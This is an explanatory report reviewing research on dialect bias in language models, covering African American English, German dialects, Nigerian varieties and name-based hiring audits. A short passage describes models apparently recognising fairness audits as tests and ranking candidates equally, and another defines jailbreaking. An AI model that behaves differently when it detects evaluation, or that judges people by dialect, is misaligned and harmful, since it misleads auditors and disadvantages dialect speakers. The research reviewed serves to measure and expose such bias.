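The researchers first used a program to insert AAE grammar into ordinary SAE sentences of 10 to 15 words. Sentences with at least three AAE features had a stereotype strength of 0.069, compared with 0.029 for those with only one. The researchers also tested eight features one at a time, using pairs of short phrases with the same meaning, such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". All eight had a stereotype strength above zero, ranging from 0.013 for leaving the "s" off a verb, as in "she sing", to 0.111 for habitual "be". These phrases contain no swear words, mistranslations or missing full stops, so the main doubts about the paired tweets don't apply to them.

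Next, the researchers used 226 short texts that had versions in AAE, Appalachian English and Indian English. Appalachian English, spoken in a mountainous region of the eastern United States, shares features such as "ain't" with AAE. Stereotype strength was 0.029 for AAE, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, which was not significantly different from zero. Similarly, "finna" scored 0.070, while "fixin to", a variant of the same expression typical of Southern dialects, scored 0.033.

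This is reasonable evidence that the models do not treat all dialects alike, but it is less clear-cut than the averages suggest. In RoBERTa, Indian English scored almost as high as AAE (0.046 compared with 0.053), and in T5, none of the three dialects had a significant effect. The measure also covers only stereotypes about Black Americans, so it would not detect equally insulting associations that a model might have with Indian English if they involved different adjectives.

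Finally, the researchers damaged the SAE tweets at random, giving each word a 25% chance of a change such as an extra letter or a deletion. The damaged tweets were much harder for the models to predict than the AAE tweets. GPT-2's perplexity, for example, was 882 on the damaged tweets and 339 on the AAE ones. Yet the damaged tweets produced weaker stereotypes, at 0.048 compared with 0.097 for AAE. If the models were only reacting to departures from SAE, the damaged tweets should have produced stronger stereotypes than AAE did.

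Even so, 0.048 is half the figure for AAE, so a general reaction to untidy text may account for part of the effect. The researchers attribute the 0.048 to random changes that happen to look like AAE, such as dropping "is" or the "g" in "-ing". They also tested "he am going", an error that does not occur in AAE, and found no stereotyping (−0.005). One invented error isn't conclusive, but together with the single-feature results it is convincing evidence that AAE grammar has an effect of its own.

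None of these tests shows that the models infer that a writer is Black and then apply a stereotype. They may associate AAE directly with insults, for example because people mock the dialect online, or they may treat it as a sign of poverty or little schooling. The unfairness to someone who writes in AAE would be much the same, but each explanation might need a different remedy.

### From word probabilities to real decisions

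The trials have attracted the most attention and are the furthest from real life. The only evidence was a tweet that had nothing to do with a crime. Hofmann and colleagues, who oppose using language models to decide such cases, chose this design to isolate the effect of dialect. It is a reasonable way to detect bias, but it cannot show how much the bias would matter in a real case. When a model has nothing else to go on, even a weak association can decide the outcome. Strong evidence would probably outweigh that association, though the association might still matter in a close case.

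The models did not write any verdicts. A court or an employer would normally read a model's written answer, and a model trained with human feedback may refuse the task or discuss the facts before giving a conclusion. The researchers had to restrict GPT-4 to a list of adjectives, and it answered "suspicious" only under that restriction.

The researchers did not ask for written verdicts, partly because RoBERTa is not designed to write text and some of the other models would have required jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get round a model's refusals, with unpredictable effects. The reasons models generate also often do not match how they behave. Probabilities can matter in practice because they determine what a model is likely to write, and a company could use them directly to rank applicants. But only tests of finished answers can show whether a bias in the probabilities carries over into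 those answers.

Informality does not seem to explain the models' judgements, because the unpaired SAE tweets also contain plenty of slang, swearing and "lol", and the inserted features had an effect even in ordinary sentences. Few people write a job application the way they write a tweet, but employers may still see tweets, since some companies use software to analyse applicants' posts. Most AAE speakers can adjust their style to the occasion, though, and the study did not test how models treat a carefully written letter with a few features of the dialect.

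The age of the models is a more serious limitation. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and companies have since changed how they train their models. Newer models in the study were not reliably fairer, as the conviction rates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show, but this is weak evidence about today's models. Researchers have since tested newer ones, sometimes with the same paired tweets. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reuses the tweets but replaces word probabilities with ratings on a scale.

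## Later tests of dialect bias

Since the 2024 *Nature* study, other researchers have tested newer models, German dialects and Nigerian varieties of English, and have asked models for full replies, ratings and recommendations instead of single words. They also found bias against dialect speakers, but two of the studies seem to contradict the *Nature* study on what happens when a prompt names the speaker's group.

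### Replies to ten varieties of English

In an early test, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 informal messages by native speakers of Standard American English (SAE), Standard British English and eight other varieties, including African American English (AAE) and Indian, Nigerian and Irish English. Native speakers then rated the replies. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, replies to the other eight scored 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for understanding the message.

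GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension of the messages than GPT-3.5's and were warmer, but they contained 18% more stereotyping. When Fleisig and colleagues asked the models to imitate the user's way of writing, the replies showed worse comprehension and were especially prone to stereotyping, so answering people in their own dialect is not an easy way to make a model more respectful.

Speakers of different varieties wrote different messages, so their topics and tone could explain some of the gaps. A matched guise experiment avoids this problem. However, people who speak a dialect are well placed to notice condescension, and the later experiment on audio models used another AI model to rate the replies. In that experiment, accent had no significant effect on condescension.

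Failures to understand dialect also occur outside experiments. The German broadcaster DW reports that in July 2025, an AI assistant used by the city council in Derby, England, struggled to understand a radio presenter who called it on air and used local words such as "mardy" (complaining) and "duck" (dear).

### Rating tweets alone and in pairs

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as the *Nature* study. The researchers asked three models to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, rather than measuring the probability of adjectives. The traits formed six pairs of opposites, such as intelligence and stupidity, or determination and laziness. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini, presumably GPT-4o mini. All three had been through post-training, in which developers teach a model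 to be helpful and to avoid racist or sexist text. The researchers asked for each rating five times and kept the most common score. In one condition, the model saw a single tweet, and in the other it saw the AAE and SAE versions together and rated both.

To compare the ratings, the researchers used a measure called Cohen's d:

d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

The difference is the SAE version's score minus the AAE version's score, and the standard deviation measures how much this difference varies from pair to pair. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models saw single tweets, d for articulation was between 0.59 and 0.69. If the differences followed a bell curve, a d of 0.6 would mean that the SAE version scored higher in about 73% of pairs. Gaps of different sizes in points can have the same d. For example, an average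 gap of 0.3 points has the same d as an average gap of 0.6 points that varies twice as much.

With single tweets, all three models gave the SAE versions higher scores for the positive traits and lower scores for the negative ones. All 36 differences were statistically significant except Llama's for determination. Many of the effects were modest, though. Llama's effect size (d) was below 0.5 in absolute value for nine of the 12 traits.

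Most gaps widened when the models saw both versions together. DeepSeek's d values grew by 52% on average. They exceeded 0.5 in size for every trait except determination, compared with eight of the 12 traits for single tweets. These are some of the average ratings from the paired condition:

| Trait | Llama, SAE | Llama, AAE | GPT-4.0-mini, SAE | GPT-4.0-mini, AAE | DeepSeek, SAE | DeepSeek, AAE |
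|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 | 3.03 | 3.51 | 2.87 | 3.31 | 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 2.82 | 2.89 | 2.30 |
| Determination | 3.01 | 2.79 | 3.48 | 3.20 | 3.03 | 3.00 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 | 3.14 | 2.80 | 2.22 | 1.84 | 3.24 |
| Stupidity | 1.17 | 1.86 | 1.69 | 2.08 | 1.96 | 2.81 |
| Laziness | 1.43 | 1.72 | 1.76 | 2.14 | 2.12 | 3.02 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 3.23 | 2.70 | 4.11 |

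Some of the figures for GPT-4.0-mini are doubtful. According to the table, the model rated the SAE tweets as more incoherent, which contradicts the paper's description of the results. One of its figures for aggression must also be wrong, because ratings from 1 to 5 cannot have an average of 1.20 and a standard deviation of 1.08.

In Llama and DeepSeek, the widest gaps are for traits closely tied to spelling and grammar. DeepSeek's ratings of the two dialects differ by about 1.4 to 1.5 points for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, but by 0.6 points for intelligence. One SAE tweet begins "He is upstairs right now" and ends "Night night", while the AAE version begins "He up stairs right now" and ends "nite nite". A model gave both versions 3 for intelligence, but for incoherence it gave the SAE version 2 and the AAE version 5, although they are equally easy to follow. The AAE version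 also has unusual spelling and no full stops between its sentences, so dialect may not be the only reason for the difference. The *Nature* study used damaged SAE tweets to check for this, but the new study had no such test.

The paired condition matters because companies use software to rank people. Suppose a model rates two applicants separately and gives each a 3. If everyone with a 3 or more gets an interview, their dialect makes no difference. But if there is only one interview and the model compares the applicants directly, it has to choose one, and a slight bias may decide which. The paper cites a study by Hawon Jeong and colleagues in which direct comparison also magnified other biases in models that evaluate text.

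The two tweets in a pair, however, say the same thing, so the model has little to compare except dialect and spelling. Real applicants say different things, and their qualifications might outweigh dialect and spelling. The prompt for single tweets also asked only about the content of the tweet, while the prompt for pairs had the model list its scores under "Person 1" and "Person 2". Some of the increase in bias may come from this shift towards judging people.

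The researchers also tested two other versions of Llama. Both favoured SAE on much the same traits, but pairing did not reliably widen their gaps, which were smaller in the paired condition than those of Llama 3.1 8B. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are also hard to interpret. It refused to rate about 40% of the single tweets but only 11% of the pairs, and the researchers left out the refusals, so the two conditions cover different sets of tweets. Its scores were also unstable. Depending on the trait and dialect, its five ratings agreed for only 5% to 27% of the tweets, compared with 37% to 71% for DeepSeek. The best evidence that comparison increases bias therefore comes from DeepSeek.

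### German dialects

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven regional varieties such as Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. More than 40% of Germans speak a dialect. The paper cites earlier research on people, which found that dialect speakers earn less than speakers of standard German and are at a disadvantage in hiring. That research also found that Germans tend to see dialect speakers as rural, uneducated, careless, closed-minded and temperamental, but friendly.

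The researchers took 50 Wikipedia articles in each dialect, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and asked a native speaker to correct the translations. They then presented each model with two writers, A and B. In one condition, they gave the model a dialect text by one writer and the standard German version by the other. In the second, they gave it only descriptions of the writers, such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect".

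In the first task, the model had to assign ten adjectives to the two writers. Five fitted a stereotype, such as "illiterate", and five fitted its opposite, such as "scholarly". The score was

share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype + share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite − 1

If four of the five adjectives each writer received fitted this pattern, the score would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time.

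In the second task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation. For example, it had to send one writer to a job stall for psychiatrists and the other to a stall for farmworkers. The researchers scored a stereotypical choice as +1 and the opposite choice as −1, then averaged the scores.

Each task produced 120 scores, one for each combination of model, trait and condition. All but seven scores in the first task and three in the second differed significantly from zero. When GPT-5 Mini saw the texts, it scored 1.0 for "uneducated" in the adjective task and 0.91 in the recommendation task, which means that about 95% of its choices in the recommendation task were stereotypical.

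The models were inconsistent about friendliness. In nine of the 14 significant results from the adjective task, they described the dialect writer as unfriendly, contrary to what most Germans seem to think. In the recommendation task, their choices matched the human stereotype, and they tended to pair the dialect writer with a chatty colleague. A model's adjectives therefore do not always predict its recommendations, even when both tasks use the same texts.

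The highest scores look worse than they are because the models had to choose. A model that rates the dialect writer as only slightly more likely to be a farmworker may still assign that writer the job every time and score 1. Not every association is a prejudice, either. Linking dialect speakers with the countryside has some basis, since they are more common outside cities. Linking a Wikipedia article with illiteracy because it is in Bavarian is harder to excuse.

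The *Nature* study provided only modest evidence that larger models have more covert bias. The German study provides more, because it compares a smaller and a larger version of four models on each of the six traits. This makes 24 comparisons for each combination of task and condition. The table shows how often the larger version was more biased, out of the comparisons with a statistically significant difference:

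| Condition | Adjectives | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect named | 14 of 19 | 17 of 18 |
| Dialect text shown | 18 of 20 | 22 of 22 |

Bui and colleagues suggest that larger models encode more information about the world, including its prejudices. However, the evidence for the pattern comes from only four model families, with two sizes each.

As in the *Nature* study, the researchers used damaged text to check whether untidy writing alone could explain the bias. They changed about half the words in the standard German texts. The dialect texts produced more bias than the damaged ones on every trait except friendliness. The difference was significant in all models for "careless" and "rural", and in most models for the other traits. The topic of the article had little effect.

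Wikipedia articles in German dialects are an unusual sample, because people mostly speak these dialects and seldom write them at length. But the articles are longer and more formal than tweets, so the bias extends beyond casual posts.

### Race or prestige?

AAE has low prestige and a strong association with Black Americans, so comparing it with SAE cannot show whether a model is reacting to race or to prestige. The German results show that models are also biased against dialects with no particular link to a racial minority, but not how much of the penalty for AAE is due to race.

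Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji addressed this problem in a housing study that won a best paper award at the 2026 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin.

Nigerian English is common among the educated elite, in government and in the national news media, according to Agbeleoba's *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*, by Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues, reports that Nigerian Pidgin has about 120 million speakers and mixes English with Portuguese, Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and other languages. Pidgin has traditionally had much less prestige than Nigerian English.

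| Variety | Strongly associated with Black speakers? | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | No | High |
| AAE | Yes | Low |
| Nigerian Standard English | Yes | High in Nigeria |
| Nigerian Pidgin | Yes | Low |

If models penalize only race, both Nigerian varieties should do about as badly as AAE. If they penalize only low prestige, Nigerian Pidgin and AAE should do badly, and Nigerian Standard English should do about as well as SAE. If they penalize both, Nigerian Standard English should fall in between. Comparing the two Nigerian varieties is particularly useful because their speakers' likely race and nationality are the same.

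Abdullah and Orji tested ten open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. They measured how strongly each model associated the writer with adjectives such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", or "shady" and "unstable". The models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate. In Smith's interview, Abdullah says he and Orji wanted to see whether bias changes as the relationship becomes more personal.

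The models associated the varieties with different stereotypes, even though the sentences had the same meaning. This extends the *Nature* study's findings about jobs and trials to housing, but a difference between varieties does not by itself show whether race or prestige is the cause. The later study produced more than half a million scores, but they all come from the same 260 sets of sentences, so they provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence.

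The design also depends on how models treat the Nigerian varieties. A model trained mostly on American and British text may not favour a variety that has high prestige in Lagos. Agbeleoba gave GPT-4 four news texts, each in standard English and Nigerian English, and asked it to rate their professionalism from 1 to 10. GPT-4 gave the Nigerian versions lower scores and described local features as "informalities" or "errors". Four texts are a very small sample, but if other models respond similarly, a low score for Nigerian Standard English could still be a penalty for low prestige.

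Nationality is another complication. Words such as "shady" and "corrupt" could reflect a stereotype about Nigerians and fraud that does not apply to Black Americans. Nigerian Pidgin also differs from SAE much more than AAE does, so a model might rate its speakers badly because it does not fully understand them. Orji reasonably told Dalhousie News that any difference in the models' responses must come from the dialect because the meaning is the same, but a dialect can affect a model through its associations with race, nationality or class, or by being hard to understand.

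### Naming a race and naming a dialect

In the *Nature* study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated Black people only with positive adjectives when the prompt named the race. Two later studies found that naming a dialect tends to make bias worse, and both contrast this with the earlier result.

In the German study, describing a writer as a dialect speaker usually produced more bias than showing a text in the dialect. The two conditions differed significantly in 44 of 60 comparisons in the adjective task, and naming the dialect produced more bias in 70% of these. In the recommendation task, they differed in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming the dialect did so in 88%.

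The evidence on AAE is more mixed, and labels make bias worse mainly when models rate two tweets together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* repeated its ratings with labels such as "This is a tweet written in AAVE" (another name for AAE). The labels widened the gaps between dialects when DeepSeek and GPT-4.0-mini rated paired tweets, but narrowed them when DeepSeek and Llama rated single tweets.

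These results do not contradict the *Nature* study, because naming a race and naming a dialect are different tests. The prompt "A person who is black tends to be" elicits a description of a racial group, and developers train models not to insult racial groups. "Writes in Alemannic German dialect" describes only how someone writes. Bui and colleagues point out that safety work often focuses on racism and sexism but overlooks dialect. A model may therefore have learned to speak well of Black people but not of people who write in Alemannic, or even in AAE.

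The prompts also differed in what else they contained. The *Nature* study replaced the tweet with a mention of race, so the model had no writing to judge. The study of paired tweets kept the text and added a label, which may have drawn the model's attention to features it would otherwise have overlooked. In the German study, the label contrasted "dialect" with "standard German", and the word "standard" may itself suggest that the dialect writer falls short.

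A model could therefore describe Black people as "brilliant" and still score a tweet lower because it is labelled "AAVE". To compare the effects directly, researchers would have to give one model the same AAE text three times: without a label, with the dialect named, and with a statement that the writer is Black.

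## Names, stated race and dialect compared

Most tests of racial bias in hiring change only the applicant's name and don't mention race or dialect. Recent language models tend to do well on these tests, and many slightly favour applicants with typically Black names. But models of the same generation rate a text in African American English (AAE) far below the same text in Standard American English (SAE). How a model treats a group can therefore depend on which cue identifies the group.

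### How employers respond to names

Researchers first used the method on human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They randomly gave half of the résumés typically white names, such as Emily Walsh, and half typically Black names, such as Jamal Jones, so the two groups were equally well qualified on average.

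Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a white name raised the callback rate by the same amount as eight extra years of experience. Better qualifications raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black names.

The researchers took the names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not associate these names with any race, even though both are much more common among Black people. A name can signal race only to readers who make that association. Many Black Americans have names that do not suggest their race, so the results do not describe the average Black applicant.

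For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with typically white names, and a typically Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected about one of the 23 to have been wrongly identified.

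### How language models respond to names

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. Each model received one applicant at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to invite that person to a telephone interview.

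If a model gives both applicants the same answer, the pair contributes nothing to the gap. The gap in percentage points is

gap = 100 × (pairs in which only the white name got a "yes" − pairs in which only the Black name did) / all pairs

A positive gap favours white names. For GPT-3.5, it is 100 × (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12. These are some of the results:

| Model | Applicants invited (%) | Pairs, only white name invited | Pairs, only Black name invited | Gap (percentage points) |
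|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 428 | 467 | −0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023 and the only one that favoured white names. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Seven of the nine results remain significant after a correction for testing 14 models.

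Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across generations. The evidence that newer models do not favour white names is good, because it covers 13 models from eight companies, but the evidence that older models did comes only from GPT-3.5, which invited almost everyone. Gao and colleagues also write that GPT-3.5's gap was larger than the 1.6 points they attribute to Kline and colleagues, but the main figure in that study is 2.1 points, practically the same as GPT-3.5's. In relative terms, GPT-3.5 was less biased than the employers in that study, because a gap of about two points is a 9% advantage when employers contact 23% of Black applicants but only 2% when a model invites 90% of them.

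Gao and colleagues point out that a preference for Black names is also unequal treatment. This preference may depend on the wording of the job advertisement. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive wording led models to favour applicants who were not white, while wording about "cultural fit" put those applicants at a disadvantage.

An audit of newer models found no clear preference in either direction. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The models rated people from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them or ranked four of them. The audit compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and men with women. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after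 correction, including one in job applications where Black names got ratings about 0.05 points higher than white names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any measured effect of race or gender.

Models might do well on such audits because they recognise them as tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that differed only in names suggesting different races, the models nearly always identified the request as a fairness test and ranked all four people equally. But they also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties may mean that the candidates were equally good. The researchers therefore also disguised the test by giving the four people different qualifications and rotating the names among them. Few models then mentioned fairness, and the researchers still found no racial gap. The data for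 hiring were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had found in decisions about charitable aid, but the data for loans and emergency patients were not.

Ranking people side by side thus produced no detectable penalty for Black names, whereas comparing paired tweets had increased DeepSeek's bias against AAE.

### Names together with other cues

A name seldom appears alone on a real application. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each version had a name, a title such as "Mr.", pronouns, a list of affiliations and some descriptive words. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once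 as a senior expert.

The effect of race depended on the model. The researchers made 30 comparisons per model, comparing every pair of racial groups separately for men and women. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters and judged the whole profile, 19 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for DeepSeek, five for Mistral and none for Llama. On average across the models, Asian versions ranked highest and white and Native American versions lowest.

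These differences cannot be attributed to race alone, because the affiliations also differed between groups and some could count as qualifications. Some cues were also clearer than others. Four models asked to identify the groups recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the white ones only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing the Black and white versions therefore partly compares a clear cue with an unclear one.

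The results for gender were more consistent. On average across the résumés, every model in both roles estimated a higher salary for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The male and female versions also used different descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, so Keita and colleagues tested the two cues separately on 300 of the résumés. When GPT-4o-mini played an ordinary recruiter, the male name, title and pronouns did not significantly change its estimate, but the words associated with men raised it by 1.03%. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the same model had invited women slightly more often than men. An employer who tested GPT-4o-mini only with names would have missed the effect of the descriptive words.

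Keita and colleagues also cite evidence suggesting that adding realistic hiring context can bring bias back, in that case favouring Black and female candidates.

### Names and AAE in text annotation

Companies and researchers also use language models to annotate texts with labels such as "angry", "toxic" or "professional". Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models on this task. He examined names and dialect in separate experiments that shared many questions. The models answered each question "yes" or "no", so the gaps below are differences in the percentage of "yes" answers.

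In the first experiment, Törnberg inserted names associated with five ethnic groups into 211 short biographies and asked the models 39 questions about the people described. Most effects of Black names were small and unfavourable. Compared with white names, they made the models less likely to call someone self-disciplined (by 6.0 percentage points) or warm (2.3 points) and more likely to call someone aggressive (1.2 points). In each case the effect had the same direction in 18 of the 19 models, although all the models were given the same biographies and only one showed a significant difference for aggression.

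Hireability was the exception, as all 19 models were more likely to label people with Black names hireable, by 3.1 points on average. The advantage for Arab names was 7.6 points.

The second experiment used 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each in an AAE and an SAE version with the same content.

| Judgement | Average gap, AAE minus SAE (percentage points) | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
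|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 | 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 | 11 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 | 9 |

AAE lowered hireability about ten times as much as Black names raised it. Someone who tested these 19 models with names alone would have concluded that they favoured Black applicants.

The two experiments used different texts, so the sizes of the gaps are only roughly comparable. The AAE versions also combined many features of the dialect, including habitual "be", "ain't" and double negatives. Few people would use so many of them when introducing themselves to an employer, and a lighter use of the dialect might produce smaller gaps. The result for professional tone is the least surprising, since many people use "professional" to mean standard English. The results for hireability and intelligence are harder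 to defend, because the two versions gave the same information about the person.

### The same questions with four cues

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of signalling a user's race on the same questions: a first name, a direct statement such as "User is a Black male", earlier conversations by users of that race, and the question itself written in AAE. A language model wrote the AAE versions, and a native speaker reviewed them. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Users in these prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law. The correct answer never depended on the user's race.

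For each question, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then calculated the correlation between these changes for pairs of cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues changed the answers in the same pattern across questions, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their effects were unrelated.

| Cues for the same group | Average correlation |
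|---|---|
| Names from two different lists | 0.99 |
| Names and direct statements | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| AAE and other cues | 0.49 |

The correlation was 0.98 when the researchers used the same kind of cue for Black and white users, but only 0.66 when they used different cues for users of the same race. The kind of cue therefore affected the answers more than the race it was meant to signal.

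The format may explain part of this. Names and direct statements both appeared in a short note presented as the model's memory of the user, so a model that reacted to the note itself would respond to them in similar ways. The AAE prompts changed the wording of the question and had no note.

The choice of cue also changed the conclusions about bias. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no average difference between Black and white users, while AAE and direct statements of race often produced a larger one. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, Black users appeared more likely than white users to get a favourable answer with some cues and less likely with others.

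### Saying one is Black and writing in AAE

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, looked more closely at direct statements of identity. They asked two fairly small models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some requests, the user described himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man with a job in sales. In the others, the user gave no personal information and wrote in AAE, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or SAE.

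Gemma failed to complete the task more often for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were white, but it completed nearly all requests written in AAE. Qwen never refused. Haq and Saldías conclude that explicit mentions of identity trigger the models' safety training and that dialect bypasses it.

Their data do not support this well. The AAE requests differed from the others in dialect, but they also lacked the personal description. SAE requests without a description had slightly fewer refusals than the AAE requests, so leaving out the description could explain most of the improvement. Nearly all of the supposed refusals were evasive replies, such as asking the user for the full text, and very few cited a safety policy.

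The researchers also used a program to score how negative the replies were about the people they described, from 0 to 1, and subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. Replies to users who said they were Black were 0.005 less negative than replies to users who said they were white. When the instruction was in AAE, replies were 0.006 more negative than when it was in SAE. This resembles the contrast between overt and covert bias that Hofmann and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the differences are tiny. The dialect comparison also depends on one short instruction per dialect, since the sentence openings stayed in SAE.

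### Why the cues give different results

Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the biases that are easiest to spot. The bias is obvious when Lakisha gets a lower score than Emily for the same application, but few people would think to repeat the test in two dialects. This would explain why Black names raised ratings for hireability, which auditors often check, but lowered ratings for self-discipline, which they rarely check. It also fits the difference between GPT-3.5 and later models. But none of these studies compared the same model before and after such a correction, so the explanation is only a plausible guess.

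It also does not hold for every explicit cue. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examined Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed among young people of different ethnic backgrounds. Seven models associated its words with the names of people from migrant families. Stating the language variety and the ethnic backgrounds in the prompt strengthened the association by 0.36 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The explicit cue made the bias worse, as it did with named German dialects, so training may have neglected other countries' minorities as well as dialects.

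Another explanation is that names signal social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this for employers by looking up the education of mothers who had chosen the names. Among girls with the typically Black names, 61% had a mother who had finished high school, compared with 92% for the typically white names. If employers had been reacting to class, names linked with less educated mothers should have received fewer callbacks within each race. They tended to receive slightly more, though the difference was not significant. For example, 2.2% of applicants called Aisha got a callback, compared with 9.6% of those called Ebony, although girls named Aisha tended to have better-educated mothers. Kline and colleagues likewise found no significant differences between first names of the same race and gender.

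These checks concern employers, and language models may react differently. Still, a prejudice against poorer people would lower the ratings of Black names, so it cannot explain why many models favour them. Such a prejudice is more likely to explain part of the penalty on African American English (AAE).

A simpler difference is that dialect changes the sentences the model has to judge, while a name leaves the rest of the text unchanged. A model asked about professional tone or education can react to "ain't" without inferring anything about race. This probably explains much of why the two effects differ in size in Törnberg's study. The lower hireability ratings are therefore not a direct measure of racial bias, though that does not make them fair.

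Names may also be a weaker cue. Tonneau and colleagues found that models associate some cues with a group more strongly than others, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not check whether their models connected the names with race. A model that barely associates a name with a race will show little bias in a test with names, even if it might show more with a clearer cue.

### What a test with names cannot detect

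When researchers change only the name, every applicant writes in the same dialect, usually SAE. Such a test can't detect a penalty for AAE, however many applications it includes. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results may not apply when dialect reveals a person's race.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rates applicants from 1 to 5, adds 0.05 points for a typically Black name and deducts 0.5 for AAE. A test with names would find a small advantage for Black applicants. Suppose also that all Black applicants have such names, and that 30% of them write in AAE, compared with 1% of white applicants. The average effect would be 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.5, or −0.10 points, for Black applicants and −0.005 for white applicants. Black applicants would be almost 0.1 points behind on average, despite the advantage found in the test. The loss would fall entirely on those who wrote in AAE, and hiding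 the names would not help them.

How often this happens depends on what the model reads. A résumé is mostly job titles, dates and short phrases, so it has little room for dialect, and many AAE speakers would write it in SAE anyway. Cover letters, answers to open questions, chat messages and transcripts of recorded interviews contain far more of a person's own language. Companies that sell screening software, including Workday, which is being sued in California for discrimination over its software, would need to test their tools on such texts in both dialects.

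## How training produces the bias

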